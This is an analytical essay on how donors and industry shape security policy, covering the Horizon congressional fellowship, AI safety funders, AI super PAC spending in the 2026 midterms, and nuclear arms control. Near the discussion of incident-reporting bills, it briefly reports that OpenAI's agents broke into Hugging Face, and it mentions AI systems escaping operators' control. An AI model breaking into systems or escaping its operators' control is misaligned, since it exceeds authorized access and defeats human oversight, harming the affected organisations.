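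The reviewer of Parmar's *Foundations of the American Century* for CounterPunch (2012), a left-wing magazine, found the argument persuasive. A reviewer in Times Higher Education objected that Parmar jumps from the existence of the networks to a deliberate plan for American dominance. The foundations may have believed that their values would do people good. Sackley complains that Parmar leaves little room for events to contradict the theory. When the foundations paid for a forum on alternatives to globalisation, Parmar read it as an attempt to co-opt the opposition. If he treats grants to the establishment as evidence of control and grants to its opponents as evidence of co-optation, no grant could count against the theory.

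Chile is an awkward case for Parmar because Ford's money produced economists there but could not put them in charge. Ford spent more than a decade building a network of centre-left economists. After the 1973 coup, the new regime persecuted them and took its policies from free-market economists trained in Chicago.

The critics' argument depends little on donors' intent, since a donor who means well filters out questions just as effectively. In the nuclear field, critics charge that foundations funded arms control, which limits and manages arsenals, and so crowded out work on disarmament, which would abolish them. Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka wrote in 2013 of a "nonproliferation complex" of universities, think tanks, foundations and government offices. They argued that it worked to keep new states from getting the bomb and did much less about the states that already had it.

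The clearest evidence that donors decide which questions are asked is MacArthur's refusal in 2015 to fund Reppy and Kelleher's work on abolition. Ford's 1973 grants had also trained a generation in arms control. But MacArthur also paid Daniel Ellsberg and antinuclear physicists, and as it left the field it funded a network to challenge nuclear deterrence. The nuclear-armed governments also had their own reasons to keep their weapons, and more research on abolition might not have persuaded them to disarm.

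The more likely harm from leaving a question unfunded is that governments will lack a prepared plan when they want one. Carnegie deserves credit for Carter's plan because the plan was ready when senators wanted one in 1991. By the same reasoning, funders who would not pay for plans to abolish nuclear weapons share the blame if a government one day wants such a plan and finds little to use.

### How the Horizon fellowship began

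In AI policy, the dispute has centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service and its fellowship for technical specialists. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, has a doctorate in political science and worked briefly as a contractor at OpenAI. He then helped start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. While hiring there, he met people who knew the technology well but were risky to employ because they had no policy experience. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for its article *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that he could find very few programmes to send them to.

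Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try a fellowship. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and did not yet have one to host the fellowship, so Open Philanthropy housed the project and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. It then gave Horizon grants to launch as a separate organisation.

Open Philanthropy published the names and placements of the first 15 fellows. Ten specialised in AI and five in biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Max Katz, a physicist who had worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the Senate office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. A biosecurity fellow went to NTI.

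Open Philanthropy paid for one AI fellow who went to CSET, and it was also CSET's main funder. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that by October 2023 several new AI think tanks had opened in the city with money from Moskovitz and others. Some of them wanted limits on the development of advanced models. A congressional aide who looked for a second opinion could easily have got it from a group with the same funder.

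### How fellows reach an office

Applicants answer written questions, give references, have interviews and do a short paid work test. The people Horizon selects then train part-time from January to March, mostly online, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They finish with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people working on technology policy.

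Fellows match with offices in April and May. They decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. The office decides whether to take a fellow and supervises the work, while Horizon pays the salary. These details come from Horizon's call for its 2027 class, published in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

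An office can turn down any fellow, and most fellows receive several offers, so Horizon cannot place anyone in an office that doesn't want them. But the office chooses among people Horizon has already selected, and it gets their help without paying a salary. A senator's office might like a specialist in housing finance just as much, but no equivalent donor is offering one. Horizon's choice of AI and biotechnology therefore affects what Congress has the staff to work on, even if every fellow does only what the senator asks.

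### The Politico investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was then leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and his main lieutenants were Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Politico found that each of the three had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related subject, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023).

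Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who had just proposed licensing AI developers, also had a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Science Committee and the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay for such staff.

Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert is too strong for the programme as a whole, since Open Philanthropy had listed Katz's placement with Heinrich on its website the year before. But a lobbyist or constituent meeting a fellow might not have known who paid the fellow's salary.

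The critics Politico cited feared that the fellows, as part of a network concerned with long-term risks, would draw Congress's attention away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected specifically to licensing. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reports that she argued only some companies could cope with a licensing system, and that it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further".

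Raji is right about the economics. Much of the cost of getting a licence is the same for a large company as for a small one, so it weighs more on the small one, though a licensing rule that exempted smaller developers would weaken this objection. There is little evidence that the fellows had anything to do with the licensing plan. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended licensing at a hearing of Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023, so the senator could have learned of the idea without the fellows.

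Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was a conflict of interest for the AI industry to put its staff in Congress, where they might write the laws on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy is a foundation, not an AI company, but it had financial ties to the industry. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit, and Moskovitz and Tuna still held their early stake in Anthropic.

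AI companies were paying for congressional fellows too. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund six AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Heinrich and Rounds each had one, in addition to an AI fellow paid for by a safety donor. Stretton's complaint fits the fellows backed by companies better, because those companies sold the products that Congress was thinking of regulating, and a rule could cost them money directly.

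### Horizon's replies

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that it had a say in screening, training or placing the fellows. Zwetsloot said he had run the project independently from the start. He added that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to get a particular policy adopted. Horizon also told the Washington Examiner that it does not screen applicants for ideology.

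Some evidence supports this. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Its think tank hosts included the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as RAND, a research organisation that contributed to the Biden administration's AI policy. Some fellows have published essays against heavy AI regulation or against the apocalyptic arguments common among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has shaped Moskovitz's giving. One AI fellow in the first class worked on a subject other than long-term risk, equity in government technology, at the Center for Democracy and Technology.

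The filtering argument could still be right, because a programme open to every ideology can attract mostly people who already think AI is the most important subject in Washington. Testing the argument would mean comparing the fellows' views and projects with those of applicants Horizon rejected, or comparing offices that took a fellow with similar offices that did not.

Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether donors influenced policy on export controls. One Horizon profile credits a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with work "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape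 the bill. Many effective altruists favour export controls, but so do national security hawks with no connection to Moskovitz, and Banks could have been persuaded by them.

The strongest reply is that Congress needs the help. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs go into government, where hiring is slow and pay is far lower than in industry. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reports that, as recently as October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ anyone directly to work only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to be the first. In most offices, an aide covers AI along with several other subjects, and technical knowledge comes from committee staff, most of whom the majority party hires.

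Without a donor-funded fellow, a congressional office may have an overworked aide who depends on lobbyists for technical explanations, and it seldom has a neutral expert instead. This is a good argument for having fellows but a weaker one for letting donors choose the subjects and people, since Congress could hire its own specialists or fund a fellowship itself. Zwetsloot more or less agrees, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are not a long-term solution because government needs permanent, in-house expertise.

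### Horizon since 2023

The programme has more than doubled in size. According to a job advertisement, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows by January 2026 and was preparing another 35, its largest class so far. TechCongress, which also sends technologists to Congress, placed 15 in 2026. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists data privacy and energy among their subjects as well as AI. In 2025 Horizon also started a part-time career programme with grants of up to $100,000 a person. It had committed about $400,000 to the first participants and planned to increase this to more than $1 million a year.

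Pay has risen too. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and Zwetsloot said Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary. The 2027 class will get $130,000, or $78,000 for junior fellows. A new senior grade, for people with about 12 years' experience, pays at least $190,000 and will usually involve leading projects or advising senior officials. Horizon has also added a faster scheme that places experienced people in executive branch offices.

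Horizon says more than 90 per cent of its former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government. The programme exists to place people in such jobs, which is also why critics think it matters. A donor's choice of a 28-year-old in 2022 may still affect who runs an agency's AI office in 2040. But a former fellow who joins the government receives a government salary and no longer needs the donor.

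Horizon's funding has broadened, but its public filings only partly show where the money comes from. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of it, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both mainly manage donor-advised funds, so the filings do not show whose money it was. Horizon describes its donors as spread across the ideological spectrum, but outsiders cannot check this for nearly half the recorded money.

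### A community that trains its own experts

Fellowships select people who have already chosen a subject. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people make that choice. They treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. To learn what keeps the community going, they examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, technical safety research, and prize competitions.

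They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, and follows debates on online forums about how to do the most good. Those debates lead the student to a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums. The same community has supplied the problem, the reading, the career advice and the colleagues, without anyone pressing the student to believe anything.

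Money makes each step easier. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise the Future Fund, through which Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, paid for research, media and organisations in 2022. The fund dissolved within a year, when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt. The community survived, which suggests that it did not depend on any single donor, although Open Philanthropy continued to fund much of it.

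The article describes one community, and the researchers chose not to study others in depth, which limits what it can show about donors. Economists and climate scientists also have their own reading lists, prizes and career ladders, and shared values are normal in any field that people enter out of concern. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether AI safety is unusually closed or just new and well funded.

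Much of the field grew up outside universities, which is a separate reason for concern. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is that a university department usually includes people who think a colleague's whole subject is a mistake and can say so without losing their jobs. A field with a few like-minded funders has to create that disagreement deliberately.

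### Present harms and catastrophic ones

Much of the hostility to safety donors comes from a dispute over which harms deserve attention. The camp often called AI ethics works on harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs or benefits, while the AI safety camp worries more about what much more powerful systems might do. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe the conflict as long-standing but "apparent", and note that press coverage, open letters and social media posts made it more prominent.

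The objection is that attention is limited. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025), a review of the literature on existential risk, argues that speculation about extreme outcomes gets in the way of regulating the harms AI causes now. It says researchers should focus less on the worst imaginable consequences and more on how institutions actually use AI. If this is right, a donor who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on catastrophic risk hinders the regulation of present harms, even without opposing it.

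The best direct test of the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms found no such effect on the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Across the experiments, people remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

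Survey respondents, however, can worry about two issues at once, while a congressional aide has limited time and a senator may have room for only one AI fellow. Displacement is more plausible in congressional offices, and in the careers of the few people with the right training. It is less clear that funding is displaced. Moskovitz and Tuna might have spent the same sums on global health if they had never become interested in AI, in which case their AI spending took no money from work on algorithmic bias.

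Congress has acted on present harms. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. Displacement is still possible, since other bills on present harms may have failed for lack of attention. Extra interest can also increase the number of staff, as it has in Moran's office.

How much the two causes compete also depends on the proposal. Licensing divides them for the reason Raji gave. A duty to report incidents could serve both, because investigators need the same records whether a system has leaked patients' files or escaped its operators' control. In June 2026 Moran introduced a bill that would require the leading AI companies to report security breaches and dangerous capabilities. About a month later OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which most people in either camp would have called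 a future risk in 2023.

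## The view that commercial interest is the larger influence

People who worry about perspective filtering can still believe that the donors mean well. Other critics think the donors' investments explain their giving better than their beliefs do. Two groups with opposite politics make this argument about AI. Opponents of regulation, including some in the Trump administration, say that AI safety philanthropy serves AI companies, especially Anthropic. Campaign finance reformers say that AI companies and their investors are paying for a Congress that will regulate them lightly or on their own terms.

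### Safety donors and their shares

Several of the largest safety donors own, or have owned, part of Anthropic. According to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021 and sits on its board as an observer. Anthropic's announcement of that round named Tallinn as lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz as a participant. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange invested $500 million in the company in 2022, and the exchange's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024.

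Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, also has personal ties to Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. The next group of donors will be even closer to the company, since many of them will be its founders and staff. Some have begun giving to politics. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page that compiles federal election filings, lists six people at Anthropic who gave about $3.2 million in total to super PACs that favour AI safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million, and one member of the technical staff gave $999,900.

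The shares matter to the argument only if safety giving makes them more valuable. The most common explanation of how it could is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Raji objects that licensing costs weigh more on small companies, and the same objection could apply to other safety rules. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Big AI subsidizes the Left*, applies this argument to Anthropic's support for tougher state laws. Ahmed (2026) makes the argument from the left in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accusing AI firms of invoking unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

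Warnings might also work as advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. Investors do not seem to mind them. Asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, an analyst at the ratings agency S&P answered "No". Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) suggests that the danger may even count in the companies' favour, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. A company therefore risks little by issuing warnings, but this does not show why it issues them.

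In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to call for more research into whether smoking was harmful. Kayser-Bril argues that while tobacco companies manufactured doubt about a harm that scientists had found, AI companies fill the debate with harms that have not happened yet. The comparison is clever, but cigarette makers were trying to avoid regulation, and Anthropic has spent tens of millions of dollars asking for it.

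### Who pays the watchdogs

The same donors also fund many of the people who judge AI companies. Crozier reported in the Washington Examiner in September 2026 that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn the public about AI (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*).

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* covers the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI in established newsrooms. It reports that NBC, which took a fellow, disclosed that the Future of Life Institute partly funds the centre. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that donors have no say over what fellows write and that the host newsrooms have complete autonomy. Horizon defends its congressional fellows the same way, and the defence has the same gap. An editor with full control over every story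 can still run more stories about AI risk because someone else is paying for the reporter.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety. It also reports that an Anthropic researcher on SaferAI's advisory board comments on the rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. The article accepts SaferAI's three downgrades as a sign that its ratings are not simply favorable, but objects to the arrangement itself. If an early investor in a drug company paid for the institute that assessed the company's drug, the institute would have to disclose the funding even if every assessment were harsh.

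Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) extends the charge to METR, which it calls Anthropic's favoured evaluator. Much of this is guilt by association. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, objects to the chief executive's views on immigration, and to METR's work with RAND because RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government. That would make RAND dependent on taxpayers, not on AI companies. A better argument would be that if Congress required AI companies to admit outside evaluators, it would create steady demand for organisations that safety donors have built.

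### Sacks, Weiss-Blatt and the billions

Members of the Trump administration turned these arguments into an accusation. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was trying to set rules for the whole country through California (Fortune, 2025). The next month David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). As evidence that "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

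The polling does not support the claim. The same two figures appear in an Ipsos survey in which Canadians and the Dutch were about as doubtful as Americans, and nobody has attributed Dutch public opinion to Moskovitz's money. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the subjects these billionaires talk about. The Zurich survey experiments found the same ordering of concerns. Sacks, a venture capitalist with close ties to the technology industry, also has an interest of the kind he attributes to others.

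Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that technology had greatly improved human lives, that AI could do so too, and that leaders of both parties shared the organisation's view of the risks. This does not address the shares, but it is a fair reply to the charge of propaganda, since much of the organisation's AI money went to technical research.

Sacks took his $1 billion figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and the media who has spent years mapping the groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's "AI panic", put her total at half a billion dollars since 2014. The total was more than $1 billion by November 2025, and a map she published in October 2026 put it at $2.879 billion.

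The latest figure combines money donors have already spent, transfers between organisations, and Weiss-Blatt's projections of future funding. This can count a dollar twice if a foundation gives it to a fund that passes it on, and projected money cannot have influenced anything yet. The order of magnitude is still plausible, since Coefficient Giving's own figures for AI safety in 2024 and 2025, plus what it expects to commit in 2026, exceed $1.5 billion. Weiss-Blatt is right that the sum is large and that a handful of people provide most of it. But her conclusion that the movement is "a top down one" needs evidence about who set the agenda, which grant totals cannot provide.

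### What the accused reply

The fullest reply is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* by Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger close to the AI safety movement. He first argues that experts with no commercial stake in AI are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. He shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, who is also alarmed, and Yann LeCun, who is not and who runs a $3 billion AI company.

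Alexander also shows that the leaders who give these warnings held the same views before they had companies. Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate.

This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere. The survey is the weakest part of it, because researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer questions about its future. The evidence against the charge of capture is much weaker, since a company's executives can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the version of a rule that hurts their rivals most, perhaps without noticing.

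Whether Anthropic has done so depends on the rules it supports. Amodei answered Sacks in October 2025 with a statement that stressed, among other things, the company's support for AI start-ups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. The California law that Anthropic backed that year puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it poorly suited to driving out small competitors.

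### Industry money in the 2026 elections

Campaign finance reformers worry about the AI industry's political spending. In September 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and dark money groups (which need not name their donors) ahead of the midterm elections. Its paper *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes this spending as part of a campaign that began in late 2024 with a focus on Trump's incoming administration. The centre argues that a few very rich people are drowning out voters, and cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their area.

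The largest network is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national framework that would override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its purpose more bluntly as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Its super PACs had raised $80.8 million by early December, according to filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Four people gave $75 million of this. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them.

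Leading the Future itself gave a larger figure in April, when it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to report its donors, and some may have been pledges that donors never paid. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff (Curi, *AI safety money floods into political races*, 2026).

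The AI super PAC Leading the Future copied the structure of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that backed friendly candidates in both parties in 2024 and spent heavily against unfriendly ones. An article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office puts Fairshake's spending in that election at $200 million. Like Fairshake, Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The advertisements that AI super PACs fund often have nothing to do with AI. Researchers at Bellingcat, an investigative group, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic arm that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and a different advertisement that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

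In Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, describes the group's aim as building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". The group also argues that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, and that even people who care about safety should therefore want a broad coalition. Its donors can claim conviction too, since Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would cost lives. His firm was already investing in AI companies by then, whereas Amodei's warnings are older than his company. But Andreessen has been enthusiastic about technology in general for decades.

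The published totals for the election measure different things, so it is easy to mistakenly compare what donors gave with what campaigns spent.

| What the figure counts | Up to | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, on either side | September 2026 | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| Leading the Future's super PACs, raised | Early December 2026 | $80.8 million | Citation Needed |
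| Leading the Future's super PACs, spent on races | Early December 2026 | $37.6 million | Citation Needed |
| Public First's super PACs, raised | 22 October 2026 | $12.9 million | Citation Needed |
| Public First's super PACs, spent on races | 22 October 2026 | $23.3 million | Citation Needed |
| Safety groups and individual donors, spent | Mid-October 2026 | $48 million | Curi |
| All AI super PACs, spent on House and Senate races | Election day | $79 million | Stan |

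Public First, the network that favours safeguards, appears to have spent more than it raised, probably because super PACs must report election spending within days but report most donations later. Year-end reports, due in January 2027, will show the final totals.

### What the money bought

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him, and a super PAC started by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen added nearly $2 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Bores lost, as the industry's donors had wanted,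 but he came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views.

After that Leading the Future became cautious. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry, but most Republicans whom either network had backed in close races also lost. It was a bad year for Republicans, and the effect of that is hard to separate from the effect of AI money.

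A group's win rate is a poor guide to its influence. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) uses Fairshake's figures to show how groups can get such records by backing favourites. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

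A legislator might drop a bill for fear of attracting an $8 million campaign, and election results would not show it. This may be the reformers' best argument. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor and effective altruist, told Curi that he started giving to candidates because he feared a "deep-pocketed and ruthless" group would scare politicians into silence. His reaction suggests that such threats have a limit, because they also drew donations to the other side. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by technology workers, raised $11.7 million. The safety donors included a researcher at OpenAI, whose president was funding the opposition.

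### Anthropic on both lists of suspects

The best-known total for industry influence, the Campaign Legal Center's $180 million, combines money from donors who want opposite laws. It counts Anthropic's gifts alongside those of Andreessen and Brockman. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two gifts, which make up more than a fifth of the total if both are included. The reformers can reply that they object to rich companies choosing legislators at all, whichever laws the companies want. That position is consistent, but it is an argument about democracy, and the total does not measure which way donors are pushing policy.

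Anthropic's case is equally hard to reconcile with the view that safety rules benefit large AI companies. OpenAI is about as large and could afford to comply about as easily. If strict rules benefited the leading firms so much, OpenAI's president and investors would have had little reason to spend tens of millions of dollars trying to prevent them.

Many people in AI safety do not regard Anthropic as an ally either. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) and joined the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety promises and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", the same charge that Sacks's side makes. The signatories included Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund the Tarbell fellowships,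 and Geoffrey Irving, a co-founder of Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.

Some of the donors' grantees were poor choices if the purpose of safety philanthropy was to raise Anthropic's share price. But the signatories had mixed motives too. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, so both have commercial reasons to want Anthropic to be less admired.

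### Weapons makers and the Strategic Posture Commission

In the nuclear field, the commercial interest is on the side of the contractors, who earn a great deal when a government orders a bomber. Foundations that pay for arms control don't profit when a government retires a warhead.

In 2022 Congress set up the Strategic Posture Commission, twelve people chosen by both parties, to review America's nuclear strategy. Nine of them had ties to weapons contractors or to think tanks that contractors fund. The commission reported unanimously in October 2023 that the United States must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. Its recommendations included buying more of Northrop Grumman's B-21 bombers and General Dynamics's Columbia-class submarines than the Pentagon had planned.

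The nine members' ties vary widely. A paid seat on a contractor's board gives someone a personal stake in the report's conclusions, while a job at a think tank with a contractor among its many donors gives them a much weaker one. The three members without such ties signed the same report, and China's growing arsenal gave all twelve a reason to reconsider American forces. Contractors also probably hire former officials who already believe in a large arsenal. If so, they are paying people for views they already held, much as AI safety donors do.

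If Moskovitz's Anthropic stake discredits the groups he funds, this commission is at least as troubling, because its members were advising on purchases. Anyone who dismisses the commission because of its members' ties should examine SaferAI's ties as well.

### Telling interest from conviction

Motives are hard to observe, but decisions that lose people money give some evidence of them. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it, according to Alexander, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up more when he quit Anthropic in September 2026. Financial interest can't easily explain either decision. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up a personal profit when they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit, but this removes less of the conflict of interest than it seems to, because the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does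 well.

The most informative test for donors who keep their shares is whether they support rules that would make those shares less valuable. Examples include a limit on the computing power used to train the largest models, strict liability for the harm a model causes, and a government power to stop a release. Support for disclosure rules shows little, because complying with them costs a large company little. Amodei's call for companies to slow down together is ambiguous, because a slowdown would delay Anthropic's next product but would also stop rivals from overtaking it. Andreessen and Horowitz could pass a similar test by backing a national framework that placed serious duties on the companies they own, and a commissioner with ties to Northrop Grumman could pass one by recommending fewer bombers.

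Anthropic's share sale will make a better comparison possible once the lock-ups end, because some employees and founders will sell all their shares and others will keep theirs. If both groups continue to fund the same policies, the shares probably had little influence on what they funded. If those who sold start asking for limits that the others oppose, that will support Sacks's argument.

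## How insulated security decisions are, and from whom

All these accounts of donor influence depend on someone in government listening. Elite insulation is the degree to which a small group makes security decisions without pressure from the wider public. Insulation helps a donor if the group ignores voters but reads think tank reports and takes calls from old colleagues. It helps little if the group also ignores outside experts. Evidence that the public has little influence on security decisions therefore does not show that donors have more.

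### What officials want and what the public wants

From 1974 to 2002 the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations surveyed ordinary Americans and foreign policy officials every four years and asked both groups many of the same questions. Page and Jacobs compared the answers to 1,153 of these shared questions in *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?* On 73 per cent of the questions, the two groups differed by at least 10 percentage points. On 26 per cent, most officials took the opposite side from most of the public.

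The 73 per cent figure exaggerates the gap. On average only 78 officials answered each survey, so chance alone could move a result by about 11 points either way. More than half of the differences were at least 20 points, which is too large to be explained by chance alone. But the 26 per cent figure is the better guide, and it shows that officials and the public were not on opposite sides of about three quarters of the questions. Most of the officials were members of Congress or middle-ranking civil servants, not the people who advise a president in a crisis.

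Jacobs and Page (2005), in *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, used the same series of surveys to study whose opinions shape policy, which a difference of opinion alone does not reveal. The surveys had also covered business executives, union leaders, and experts at universities and think tanks. Jacobs and Page tested which group's views best predicted officials' views with the other groups' views held constant, and whether a group's answers in one survey predicted what officials thought in the next. Business leaders with international interests had the largest effect, followed by experts and then labour. The public had the smallest effect, except under particular conditions.

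The result for experts matters most here, because foundations pay many of them. Jacobs and Page warn that business may in turn influence the experts. Officials, executives and professors might also reach the same opinions without influencing one another, because they often went to similar universities and earn similar incomes. Using earlier answers to predict later ones does not rule this out.

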